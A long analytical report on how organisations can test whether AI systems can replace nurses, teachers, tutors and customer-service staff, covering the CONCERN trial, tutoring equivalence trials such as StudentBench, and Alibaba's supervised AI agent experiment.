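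Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, asked whether charting patterns add anything to vital signs. Two of CONCERN's developers were on the team. They used records of 63,285 intensive-care admissions across the United States to predict death or cardiac arrest at least 12 hours ahead, with these results:

| Information used | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of cases caught |
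|---|---|---|
| Vital-sign score | 12% | 24% |
| Number of entries | 19% | 23% |
| Both | 26% | 28% |

Models using only the number of entries found cases about as well as models using the readings, and raised fewer false alarms. Combining the two worked best, so each contained information the other lacked. The models were simpler than CONCERN, and they still missed most cases. Doctors also order more frequent checks for sicker patients, so the number of entries probably reflects more than the nurse's worry.

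### What the CONCERN trial found

*Nature Medicine* published the trial's results in April 2025. Rossetti and colleagues found a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, in addition to the 35.6% lower risk of death and the 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. They found no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions. They report that stays were 11.2% shorter, but the average stays in their 2024 preprint, 6.6 days against 7.2, imply about 8.6%.

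NEJM Journal Watch gives absolute death rates of 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. That is a large effect for a coloured icon, and the way the trial counted deaths may account for some of it. In the preprint, each stay is classified only by its first serious event, so a patient who moved to intensive care and later died there counts as a transfer, not a death. An increase in transfers may therefore have lowered the death count. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because transfers rose by about 0.18 percentage points while deaths fell by 0.40. Even if every additional transfer had ended in death, that would account for less than half the difference. The trial also took place in only two health systems, during the pandemic, and Rossetti is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology.

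None of these figures estimates what would happen if a hospital removed the nurses' attention, since nurses kept watching patients in both groups.

### Whether automated charting would erase the signal

CONCERN relies on entries that nurses choose to make. If bedside monitors sent every patient's vital signs to the record every five minutes, all patients would have the same number of entries, and nobody could use that number to tell which patients had worried a nurse. No study appears to have tested how automated charting affects the signal, so what follows is inference.

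Seven of the 15 kinds of entry record whether someone measured vital signs, and these are the most exposed to automation. Comments and withheld medicines still involve a decision, so automation should affect them less. CONCERN's developers predicted in 2021 that streaming data from monitors would reduce manual entries but that nurses would add more comments, and they planned to adapt the model. That is plausible, but comments are optional and a busy nurse may not write one. The notes may also become less informative if AI writes them. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026) quotes clinicians who worry that such notes leave out a patient's mood and the doctor's uncertainty.

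Nurses count breathing by hand for most patients, which gives them a reason to stand at the bedside and look. A monitor that counts breaths removes that reason, and the nurse may then see less of the patient's face. That would not necessarily harm the patient. Ward staff interviewed for *You Can't Be With Your Patients All the Time* (2026) thought that wearable monitors helped them recognise deterioration early, partly because they could follow trends from the nurses' station.

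A hospital could find out by automating charting on some wards first and checking whether CONCERN still predicts deterioration as well there as on other wards. The register should also record what each trace depends on, because automating one task can remove the evidence an organisation needs to tell whether a different function has survived.

### What test scores miss about teachers

Schools measure teachers' work by test scores, and they also keep records of attendance and discipline. Jackson (2018), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, used those attendance and discipline records to look for effects of teachers that the tests did not detect.

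The standard method, called value-added, uses pupils' earlier results and background to predict how they will do. If a teacher's pupils regularly beat the prediction, the difference is an estimate of the teacher's effect. Jackson calculated this separately for test scores and for an index of behaviour, so each teacher had two ratings. The index combined absences, suspensions, course grades and whether the pupil moved up to the next year on time. *The Full Measure of a Teacher* (Jackson, 2019) describes the data for a general audience. They covered about 574,000 ninth-grade pupils, mostly aged 14 or 15, in 872 North Carolina high schools between 2005 and 2012.

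The two ratings were only weakly related. Nearly 40% of teachers in the bottom third on behaviour were above average on test scores, compared with 58% of those in the top third. A school that chose teachers by test scores would do only slightly better than chance at choosing those who keep pupils attending and out of trouble.

Jackson then looked at which rating predicted whether pupils finished high school. He rated each teacher on pupils from other years, so that one unusually good class couldn't inflate both the rating and the result. A pupil whose teacher was at the 85th percentile for test scores, rather than average, was 0.12 percentage points more likely to graduate on time. For a teacher at the 85th percentile for behaviour, the gain was 1.46 points. If such a teacher has 100 pupils a year, one or two more of them will graduate on time. Neither the teacher nor the head could notice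 that in the classroom, and the pupils graduate three years later, when they have other teachers.

These results have two weaknesses as a guide to replacing teachers. Teachers influence part of the behaviour index directly, so one who marks generously or doesn't report misconduct may look better than they are. Jackson warns against attaching rewards to the index for this reason, and suggests measuring pupils' behaviour the following year, when the teacher can no longer affect the records. The study also compares teachers only with one another, so it shows that pupils gain from a teacher who is good in this respect, but not how they would fare with software. A tutoring trial that measured only test scores wouldn't show that either.

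The ratings also don't show what the best teachers did. Experience, certification and the teachers' own exam results helped to predict their effect on test scores, but none was significantly related to their effect on behaviour. A job advertisement based on those qualifications would not select for teachers who improve behaviour. To complete the register, someone would have to observe the teachers with the highest behaviour ratings in their classrooms and write down what they do when a pupil stops turning up.

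### A register for a ward nurse

A register for a nurse on a general hospital ward might begin with these five functions:

| Function | Who benefits | Trace | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change | The patient, and doctors who can act sooner | Extra checks, entries at unusual hours, optional comments | Share of emergencies in which someone had already recorded a concern, and how many hours earlier |
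| Holds back a scheduled medicine when giving it would be unsafe | The patient | A late or missing dose | Episodes of low blood sugar among patients on insulin, and the reasons for a sample of withheld doses |
| Warns doctors that a normal reading is misleading | The patient and the doctor on duty | A comment beside the oxygen reading | Time between the comment and a doctor's visit |
| Comforts patients and talks with them | The patient and the family | Usually none | Minutes of conversation on a sample of shifts, and a question to patients when they leave |
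| Takes relatives' concerns to someone who can act | The patient and the relatives | A note or a request for review, if anyone writes one | Share of relatives with a concern who say that someone acted on it |

A hospital that compiled its register from electronic records alone would probably leave out the comfort nurses give patients. It should start measuring this before AI takes over any work, so that it has a figure to compare with afterwards. The figure may be low, since comfort is among the first things nurses drop when they are short of time. The register should record it even so, because it is meant to show what the ward provides, not what its nurses would like to provide.

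Staff may overstate what they do, especially if they expect the list to decide whether they keep their jobs. *Analysis of nursing notes and mapping of nursing surveillance activities*, a study of a Korean hospital's records, cites earlier evidence that nurses document fewer interventions than they believe they carry out. They may forget to record some or remember doing more than they did, and the records don't show which. An evaluator can ask for recent cases with dates, look for a colleague or patient who remembers them, and mark the rest as unconfirmed. Deleting every unconfirmed entry would be a mistake, because work that leaves no record is the hardest to confirm and the easiest to lose. Managers who have already budgeted for the saving have an incentive to understate what staff do, so they shouldn't have the final say on what the list includes.

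These methods can't find every function in advance. If a doorman keeps people from sleeping in the entrance, an observer sees only that nobody sleeps there. Guests won't mention this when asked what they would miss about him, and if he has never been away for long, nobody can study what happens without him. In Sutherland's story, the hotel found out after six months. The organisation should therefore set a date to reopen the register after the switch. It should also keep in touch with a few people who used to do the job, because they may recognise a new problem as something they used to prevent.

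## Comparing AI with people before the switch: tutoring

Once an organisation has a register of functions, it can run the AI system alongside its staff and compare the results. Tutoring shows how to do this and what can go wrong. Researchers have run several randomised trials of AI tutors since 2023, and a tutor's job includes getting a reluctant pupil to try, which test scores may not measure.

An *equivalence test* checks whether two options differ by less than a limit fixed in advance, in either direction. A *non-inferiority test* checks only that the new option isn't worse than the existing one by more than the *non-inferiority margin*, the largest shortfall the evaluator agrees in advance to accept. A school that wants to replace its tutors usually needs only non-inferiority, since it is unlikely to object to pupils learning more.

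### From the register to a verdict

Suppose a college wants to know whether an AI tutor could take over its one-hour maths sessions. It first chooses outcomes from the register. A later test can show whether students understood the explanations. Attendance at the next session, or the number of problems a student attempts, can show whether the tutor kept them working. A tutor may notice only once a year that a student is ill, which is too rare for a trial to compare. The college could stage a few such cases or keep a person responsible for them. The AI can pass the trial without performing any function that the trial leaves out.

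Each added outcome makes the trial less likely to confirm that the AI is as good as the tutors on all of them. Suppose the AI is as good on five unrelated outcomes, and the trial has an 80% chance of confirming this for each one. The chance of confirming all five is 33%. The college therefore needs either a larger trial or a short list of the outcomes it cares about most.

Next, the college sets the margin, which should depend on how much students could lose. If students with a human tutor gain seven points more than students with no tutor, a margin of four points would let the AI pass after losing more than half of that benefit. A smaller margin protects students better but requires many more of them. If students' gains have a standard deviation of 16 points, the college needs about 275 students per group for an 80% chance of confirming true equivalence with a margin of four points, and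 about 1,100 with a margin of two. The college has to choose the margin before it sees any results, so that it can't pick one the AI happens to meet.

The college then assigns students to the AI or a human tutor at random. If students chose for themselves, the keenest might all choose the same kind of tutor, and the college couldn't tell whether their results came from their keenness or the quality of the teaching.

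Finally, it calculates the average difference, AI minus human, with a confidence interval, which is a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For equivalence, researchers usually take a 90% interval and require both ends to lie inside the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the AI is worse by the margin or more, and the other to rule out that it is better by that much. Non-inferiority depends only on the lower end. With a margin of four points, four possible results would read as follows:

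| AI minus human | 90% interval | Equivalent? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| −1 | −9 to 7 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | Not shown | Yes |
| −2 | −3 to −1 | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows have the same average, but the trial in the second row was so small that its result is inconclusive. In the bottom row, the AI is slightly worse but still passes. The college accepted a loss of that size when it set the margin, but it might not accept another one with every new system.

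### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

When an ordinary significance test finds no difference between two groups, the groups may be alike, or the trial may have been too small to detect the difference. A company that wanted to report "no significant difference" could therefore do so most easily by running a small trial. With 20 students in each group and the same spread of gains, the 95% interval for the difference in average gains would extend about ten points either side of the estimate. Even if both groups gained the same amount on average, the data would still be compatible with an AI tutor that lowers students' gains by about ten points.

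In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) compared hints written by ChatGPT 3.5, hints written by human tutors, and no hints. Their 274 participants were online workers practising algebra or statistics. The abstract reports that learning gains did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hint, and that only ChatGPT's hints produced significantly larger gains than no hints.

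These results are consistent if "no significant difference" means only that the trial couldn't establish whether there was a difference. If it meant "equal", ChatGPT's hints would equal the human hints and the human hints would equal no hints, so ChatGPT's hints could not also be better than no hints.

### What StudentBench found

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) used an equivalence test to compare AI tutors with human experts. Handshake AI funded the study and recruited 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 24, through a platform for students. Each took a 27-question test modelled on either the Quantitative section (maths) or the Verbal section (reading and vocabulary) of the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Participants reviewed their mistakes for about five minutes, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos.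 Afterwards they took a second test of matching difficulty, without help.

The trial took place in summer 2026. The AI tutors taught by text chat and used models ranging from the small Gemma 4 31B to GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The human tutors taught by video call. All of them had either written GRE questions for a testing company or tutored for at least five years. Northcutt and colleagues set the margin at a quarter of a standard deviation of students' gains, with these results in percentage points:

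| Section | AI minus human | 90% interval | Margin | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 0.88 | −1.80 to 3.56 | ±4.14 | Yes |
| Verbal | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 | ±3.89 | Not shown |
| Both | −0.58 | −2.18 to 1.03 | ±4.09 | Yes |

The combined result averages a small AI advantage in maths with a larger shortfall in Verbal. The whole Verbal interval lies below zero, so the human tutors probably taught that section better, and the lower end of the interval falls outside the margin. For a college that wants help only with reading, the Verbal result is the more relevant one. Northcutt and colleagues tested whether the gap between AI and human tutors differed between the sections, but the result was inconclusive, so the contrast between maths and reading may be partly due to chance.

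Human tutoring raised scores by 7.04 points more than the unrelated videos did, so a margin of 4.09 points, or about one question in 27, allowed the AI to lose 58% of that benefit. Northcutt and colleagues followed a convention from earlier research on reading and on medical treatment, which had used similar limits, rather than judging how much loss would be acceptable for students. The result was better than the margin required. Even at the lower end of the combined interval, the AI tutors would have kept about 69% of the benefit of a human tutor.

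Of the 2,469 sessions, 2,139 used AI and only 140 used a human tutor, with nine tutors in each section. With so few human sessions, thousands more AI sessions would barely have narrowed the interval. Students who share a tutor also provide less independent evidence about human tutors in general. The researchers corrected for this, but the correction rested on very little independent information. The combined result held when they left out the 86 people who took both sections, and when they left out each human tutor in turn. The Quantitative result was less secure. A simpler analysis, which did not adjust for starting scores or test version, did not establish equivalence in either section.

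A college would also buy a single AI tutor rather than the average of 13. Six of the 12 tutors used in both sections individually passed an equivalence test. The cheapest, Gemma 4 31B, cost about seven cents a session, compared with an assumed $75 for a human tutor. Its students gained 1.09 points less than those with human tutors, and the interval ran from −3.93 to 1.75, just inside the equivalence margin. At the lower end of that interval, the students would have lost more than half of the benefit. Many colleges might still accept that risk at that price, particularly if the alternative is no tutor.

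### Who stayed, and why

Northcutt and colleagues kept 2,469 sessions and excluded 1,441 records. Of the excluded records, 612 had starting scores outside the eligible range, which the tutor can't have caused. Another 267 showed too little effort on the tests, and 202 were incomplete. These last two groups could matter, because a poor tutor may leave students too discouraged to finish. The paper doesn't break the exclusions down by condition, so readers can't tell whether more students gave up with AI or with a person.

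One rule, applied only to AI sessions, required students to send at least three messages, submit at least five practice answers and attempt at least three different problems. The researchers excluded 186 sessions that did not meet it. The exclusions apparently did not inflate the AI's results, although such a rule could do so by removing students the AI failed to engage. When the researchers restored 184 of those sessions, the combined difference moved slightly in the AI's favour, from −0.58 to −0.43. They did not repeat the equivalence test with the restored sessions.

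Including students who barely take part can hide a difference in teaching, which is a good reason to exclude them. Suppose an AI tutor is five points worse than a person for students who engage, but 40% of students ignore whichever tutor they get. The average gap across all students is then only three points, and the AI could pass a test that allows a gap of up to four.

Excluding students who don't engage with their tutor can hide a difference in participation. Suppose both tutors raise scores by six points among students who engage, but 95% engage with the human tutor and only 60% with the AI. An analysis of engaged students would find no gap. Averaged over all students assigned to each tutor, the human adds 5.7 points and the AI adds 3.6. An evaluator should do both analyses and adopt the AI only if it passes both.

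Paying participants created another problem that no analysis can fix. They received $50 for completing a session, whatever they scored. This was a fair way to recruit them, but it gave them a reason to stay for the hour even if the tutor bored them. If part of a tutor's job is persuading people to stay, neither the AI nor the human had to do that part here.

Even though students were paid, their participation varied between AI tutors. Among sessions that met the other criteria, the share that fell below the minimum ranged from 3.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 15.0% with Claude Opus 5. Students in the Quantitative section sent fewer messages when replies were slower, and those who solved more practice problems gained more. These are correlations, so they don't prove that faster replies would improve learning. But a college could treat the share of students who take part as an outcome, instead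 of using it only to decide whom to exclude.

### Children who never opened the program

In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) measured participation directly in two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 primary-school children. In one trial, 174 children used it at after-school programmes. In the other, 181 used it during the school day. Some children worked alone, and others worked in small groups with a human tutor, either a programme staff member or a middle-school pupil. The human tutors chatted with the children, encouraged them and fixed technical problems, but did not teach reading.

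Staff were supposed to give every child at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Among the children assigned to work alone, only 60.7% in the after-school trial and 53.3% in the in-class trial ever used the AI tutor. Counting those who never used it, these children averaged about two minutes of use a week after school and five minutes in class. The children who used it were more likely to be high achievers and less likely to receive special education. Excluding those who never used it would therefore have removed many of the children who most needed help with reading.

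The human tutors spent about half of each session on conversation, which left less time for the program. Even so, children with a human tutor read 71% more stories a week after school and 80% more in class. These increases were small in practice. After school, the average rose from 0.28 to 0.48 stories a week. The tutors also did not clearly increase the share of children who ever used the program.

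Reading scores did not improve, but this is weak evidence that encouragement can't improve them. Over the whole trial, the extra practice came to about 22 minutes per child after school and 98 minutes in class. The program's supplier says children typically need at least 30 minutes a week to benefit. With so little extra practice and so few children, the trials could easily have missed a real effect.

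Human support had a larger effect where pupils practised regularly. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026) followed 635 pupils at an American middle school who used IXL, adaptive maths software that isn't a chatbot. The pupils used it without tutors in the autumn, and in the spring university students tutored them by video twice a week. Among pupils near the middle of the ability range, time on task rose by 25% and growth on a standardised test by 61%. Every pupil had access to a tutor in the spring, so other changes during the year may explain part of the improvement. The tutors also explained maths, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of encouragement.

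These findings are compatible with StudentBench, because an AI tutor may teach a paid adult about as well as an expert does and still achieve little with a seven-year-old who never logs in. The trials with children show that giving them access to an AI tutor doesn't guarantee that they will use it. None of the trials included a group taught only by people, so they don't show that a human reading teacher would have done better.

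### When a person checks every message

Results from a supervised AI can also mislead an organisation that plans to remove the supervisor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a model Google had tuned for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When pupils assigned to tutoring got a maths question wrong, the software randomly connected them by text chat to either a human tutor or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor.

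After a supervised AI session, pupils answered 66.2% of first questions on the next topic correctly, against 60.7% after a session with a human alone. The difference was 5.5 points (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4). A school that had set a margin of two points in advance could have called the supervised AI non-inferior, but not equivalent to a human alone within five points, because the supervised AI may have been more than five points better.

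The tutors read every draft before the pupil saw it, and changed or replaced about a quarter of them. Of those edits, 44.3% changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% changed the tone or added a personal touch. One tutor wanted to greet a pupil she had helped before, but LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions. There were only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, so the tutors contributed mainly judgment about the pupil rather than corrections to the maths.

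This trial did not test AI without tutors, although the SCALE Initiative concluded from it in *Research Notes* that AI can be a reliable teaching tool on its own. About one draft in nine needed a change of pace, and nobody knows how many pupils would have given up if those drafts had reached them unchanged. A school that wants to remove the tutors needs a trial without them, with someone ready to step in if a pupil is at risk.

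The design also limits what the trial can show about relationships. The same pupil could have a human tutor on Monday and LearnLM on Wednesday, so any trust built on Monday might have helped on Wednesday. This made the comparison of single sessions more precise, but the trial couldn't measure the effect of months with one kind of tutor. Some tutors also said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM. If they used these in their own sessions, the measured gap would be smaller than the real one.

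Instead of replacing its tutors, a school can use AI to help them. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested software that suggests replies to human tutors while they teach. According to the SCALE Initiative, the software raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by four percentage points, and by nine points among pupils of lower-rated tutors. A trial that compares only the AI with the existing service could miss an option that is better than both.

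### After the help stops

Some measures of learning include the AI's work. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 high-school pupils one of two tutors built on GPT-4, or no AI. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had instructions designed to protect learning. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute maths sessions.

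During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the protected version, so a school that judged the tutors by these grades would have called both a success. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, because they had relied on it instead of learning to do the work themselves. The protected version largely avoided this harm, but *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) points out that pupils who used it learned no more than those without AI.

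Oreopoulos and colleagues tested more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils about a week after a maths session in March 2026. All had used the same practice software, some with an AI tutor and some without. Among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on a type of question they had practised, though the evidence for this was marginal. They did no better on the equivalent question from a topic they hadn't practised.

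The rule about three correct answers also shows why the delay matters. It raised the share of pupils who reached that target on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but on its own it produced no clear gain a week later. The target measured what pupils could do during practice, and much of that did not last.

AI help doesn't always discourage effort. In an experiment with 334 university students, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) report that AI tutoring improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading (*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*). The effect depends on the tutor's design and who uses it, so a school needs to test the version it plans to buy.

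StudentBench avoided the Turkish trial's problem by having students take the final test without AI, but they took it immediately after the tutoring. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the gains lasted, and argue that long studies risk describing models that are already out of date. That risk is real, but a school can reduce it by making a first decision on the immediate results and testing the same students again later in the year. As with Jackson's teachers, some effects may appear only in attendance or graduation.

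### Believing that the tutor is human

Pupils may respond differently to a tutor depending on whether they think it is a person. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) set out to isolate this effect. Twenty-seven computer science students each had two tutoring sessions by text chat, one with a "human" and one with an "AI". The same researcher wrote both tutors' messages, following the same guidelines.

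Students rated the two tutors equally on how competent the session made them feel. The median rating for their relationship with the tutor was 19 out of 24 for the "human" and 16 for the "AI", and a large part of the gap came from the statement "The tutor cares about me." None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a sample of 27 students is too small to rule out an effect of the label.

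The interviews suggest how labelling a tutor "human" or "AI" might affect learning. Eleven students doubted that an AI could really care or connect with them. Five felt more pressure with the "human", which motivated some to work harder. Others found it easier to make mistakes or ask repeated questions when they thought no person was judging them. Believing the tutor is human could increase effort in one pupil and make another afraid to ask for help. The study did not measure learning, so we can't tell which effect is larger. Vu and colleagues also didn't check whether students believed the labels, and several students said the "human" sounded like AI.

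A trial would need four groups to separate the quality of the work from beliefs about its source, with human and AI tutors each described as human to some pupils and as AI to others. Comparing human and AI tutors with the same label would measure the difference in their work, while comparing labels for the same tutor would measure the effect of pupils' beliefs. This requires deception, which may be acceptable in a short experiment that ends with an explanation, as this one did, but not in a school's ordinary teaching. A school can instead tell everyone that they may get either kind of tutor, without revealing which.

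In one of the larger trials, Google and Eedi told pupils that tutors might use AI and kept the screen the same in both kinds of session, so the result mostly reflects the tutoring itself. In another, StudentBench, one group saw a person on video and the other typed to a chatbot. That comparison combined the quality of the teaching, the medium and whatever students believed about their tutor. It is closer to what a college would get by switching to AI, but it can't show what caused any gap between the groups.

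### A checklist for the trial

The people running a trial should write down their answers to these questions before it starts. Someone who doesn't benefit from the saving should approve the margin.

| Subject | Questions to answer in advance |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | Which functions in the register does each measure cover, and which have no measure? How much of the benefit of the human service could the AI lose and still pass? Will people do the final test without AI? |
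| Exclusions | Do the same rules apply to both groups? How many people in each group dropped out, and at what stage? Does the AI pass both with and without the people who barely took part? |
| Duration | Is the trial long enough for novelty to wear off and for people to get to know a tutor? When is the delayed test, and who will pay for it? |
| Disclosure | What will participants know about who is helping them, and will users know the same after the switch? Will a person still review the AI's messages then? |
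| Who takes part | Do participants include people who are reluctant, struggling or new to the service? Does the trial pay or supervise them in a way that ordinary users won't experience? Are there enough human workers in the comparison to represent the existing service? |

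## Breaking the results down by type of case: customer service

In a trial, an AI system can do as well as people on average while giving one group of customers much worse service. The average will drop noticeably only if that group is large or its service is far worse, so an evaluator also needs separate results for each type of case. A good example comes from Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Taobao's customer service workers handle up to a million chats on the busiest days.

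### The Alibaba experiment

In 2024, Alibaba introduced an AI agent that could identify a customer's problem, ask follow-up questions and carry out a solution from the company's standard procedures. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with this agent in August 2024. For 17 days, 302 workers had the agent and 345 did not. The researchers compared how each group's results changed from the two weeks before the experiment. The data cover 680,676 chats.

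Alibaba's software labelled a chat "AI-eligible" if it concerned a standard issue, most often a payment. Only 5.8% of chats qualified. In the group with the AI agent, the agent handled these chats under a worker's supervision, and the worker handled all other chats as before. The worker could watch the agent's chats in a separate window and take over at any time. Two algorithms also monitored each of these chats, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests beyond the agent's abilities, and either could transfer the chat to the worker. In the control group, workers handled every chat themselves.

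The researchers used three measures:

- **Duration** is the time from the start of a chat to its end, which averaged just under eight minutes.
- **Repeat contact** means that the customer came back about the same issue within seven days. This happened after 43% of chats.
- **Rating** is the customer's score from one to five. Customers rated 17% of chats and gave an average of 3.57.

| Chats | Share of total | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
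|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | −3.2% | No significant change | No significant change |
| AI-eligible | 5.8% | −16.8% | No significant change | −0.412 |
| All others | 94.2% | −1.8% | No significant change | +0.091 |

The software applied the AI-eligible label in both groups, so each row compares similar chats and keeps the benefit of randomisation.

### How the average hid the loss

Customers with AI-eligible chats gave ratings 0.412 points lower, a large drop on a five-point scale. Because these were only 5.8% of chats, the drop lowers the overall average by just 0.024 points (0.058 × 0.412). A manager who saw only the top row would conclude that chats got faster without any loss of quality.

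The experiment could not have detected so small a change. The margin of error on the overall rating was about 0.065 points either way. If nothing else had changed, ratings in AI-eligible chats would have had to fall by about 1.1 points for the overall decline to be statistically significant.

Ratings for the other chats rose, which added 0.942 × 0.091, or 0.086 points, to the average. That is more than three times what the AI-eligible chats took away. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to workers having more attention to spare, since those with the agent switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one. This supports the earlier objection that people can use the time AI saves to do what AI leaves out. However, the improvement went to customers with unusual problems and didn't help those with routine payment questions, whose service was rated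 worse.

Pay may also have contributed. Workers could earn a quality bonus on the other chats, but their pay for AI-eligible chats depended only on how many they completed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that workers in this position will put more effort into the chats that offer a quality bonus.

As in the tutoring trials, the finding of no significant change in repeat contacts is not evidence that they stayed the same. In AI-eligible chats, the estimate was a rise of 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.6 to a rise of 5.2. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the estimated rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

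The 2024 agent could attempt few chats, and current systems can handle many more. If AI handled half of a company's chats, the same drop of 0.412 would lower the average by 0.21, which an experiment of this size would detect. Even then, a serious loss in a smaller group, such as customers reporting fraud, might not show up in the average.

### Chats that AI finished alone

Wang and colleagues next divided 11,069 of the AI agent's chats by how they ended and compared each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

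| How the chat ended | Share of AI's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 | −0.858 |
| Algorithm transferred it for a technical reason | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 | −0.007 |
| Algorithm transferred it because the customer was frustrated or doubtful | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.928 |
| Supervisor chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 | −0.524 |

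The paper reports that chats AI finished alone were 64.6% shorter, but this figure is a difference in logarithms, which is close to a percentage only when the change is small. The ordinary percentage is about 48%, and the table gives all changes in duration as ordinary percentages. The same conversion turns the 16.8% reported for all AI-eligible chats into 15.5%. The change in repeat contacts is clear only for frustrated customers, and the fall after supervisors chose to take over is weak evidence.

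When the problem was technical, people who took over from the AI rescued the chat. These chats took longer, but customers rated them about as highly as chats a person had handled throughout. Chats with frustrated customers went much worse. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, calls the failure to rescue these chats the paper's key finding.

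Yet these chats were too few to explain most of the drop in ratings. Multiplying each group's share of chats by its change in rating and adding the results gives a total drop of 0.45 points. Chats with frustrated customers account for 0.08 points, and chats that AI finished alone account for 0.30, or two-thirds. The chats that AI finished alone were a clear success by duration and repeat contacts. Customers came back no more often than usual, no algorithm flagged a problem, and no supervisor stepped in.

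These comparisons are weaker than the randomised ones because they rely on matching. A chat that a person handled from the start has no escalation type, so the researchers matched each AI chat to a control chat with a similar issue, customer and worker, and a first message of similar tone and urgency. Matching on the first message can't account for what happened later in the chat. A customer who became furious with the AI may be paired with one who began just as calmly but had an easier problem. The figures for frustrated customers therefore probably overstate the harm.

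For chats that AI finished alone, the bias probably favours AI, because the transfers had already removed many of the difficult chats, while the matched human chats may still include some. AI's ratings were still much lower. However, a customer who gives up and leaves early also produces a short chat with no transfer. The matched results for ratings are at least consistent with the randomised one, since their total of −0.45 is close to −0.412.

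### Less effort with frustrated customers

After the algorithm transferred a frustrated customer, the supervisor sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical transfer. The researchers used a language model to score what supervisors wrote. Supervisors were rated proactive in 44% of chats with frustrated customers and 57% of technical ones. With frustrated customers, they also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions. Their empathy scores were almost the same, at 1.71 out of 3 with frustrated customers and 1.73 in technical chats.

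If care means acting in the customer's interest, supervisors gave frustrated customers less care, though their messages sounded just as kind. A reviewer who scored only tone would have missed this.

Lu suggests that workers know how hard it is to win back an angry customer and therefore try less. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what workers believed. These transfers tended to come late in the chat, so the customer might already have answered many of the necessary questions. Workers also received no bonus for quality, which could have discouraged effort.

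When supervisors took over on their own initiative, they stepped in earlier and ratings fell less. Early help may be the reason, or supervisors may have picked the chats they thought they could save. Alibaba could find out by randomly varying how much frustration triggers a transfer.

### Customers who gave no rating

Five out of six chats had no rating. The share of chats with a rating was similar in both groups of workers, which suggests that AI didn't change how many customers responded. It could still have changed which customers responded. Some people may give five stars to thank a helpful worker but see no reason to thank software. Ratings would then fall even if the service were equally good. If customers who gave up on the AI left without rating it, the true fall would be larger than the measured one.

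If AI made no difference to customers who didn't rate their chats, the average fall across all AI-eligible chats would be 0.17 × 0.412, or 0.07 points. If it affected them as much as those who did, the fall would be 0.412 points, and if it affected them more, the fall would be larger.

The matched data suggest that whether customers rate a chat depends on how it went. Customers rated 23% of chats in the comparison for frustrated customers and 15% to 17% in the other three. Half the chats in each comparison were human-handled controls. If customers rated the usual 17% of those, they rated about 30% of the chats that ended in frustration. Unhappy customers may therefore be overrepresented in the ratings.

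A company can reduce this uncertainty by contacting a random sample of customers and following up with those who don't respond. It can also have reviewers score a random sample of transcripts, including unrated ones, without telling them whether AI or a person wrote the replies.

### Communication style or lost care

Wang and colleagues think the low ratings for chats that AI finished alone probably reflect its communication style rather than a failure to solve problems. Their main evidence is that repeat contacts did not rise. If AI had left more problems unsolved, more customers should have come back.

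But customers come back about the same issue only if they know it is unresolved and think it is worth trying again. A sample chat in the paper's appendix shows how AI could miss something without causing a repeat contact. A customer had paid 653 and received a refund of 598. The AI agent found that the refund had gone through and told the customer there was no problem. The customer kept asking, and a worker took over. The worker noticed that the customer had not claimed a service fee and refunded the rest. A less persistent customer might have accepted the AI's answer, and the chat would then have been short, with no transfer and perhaps no repeat contact.

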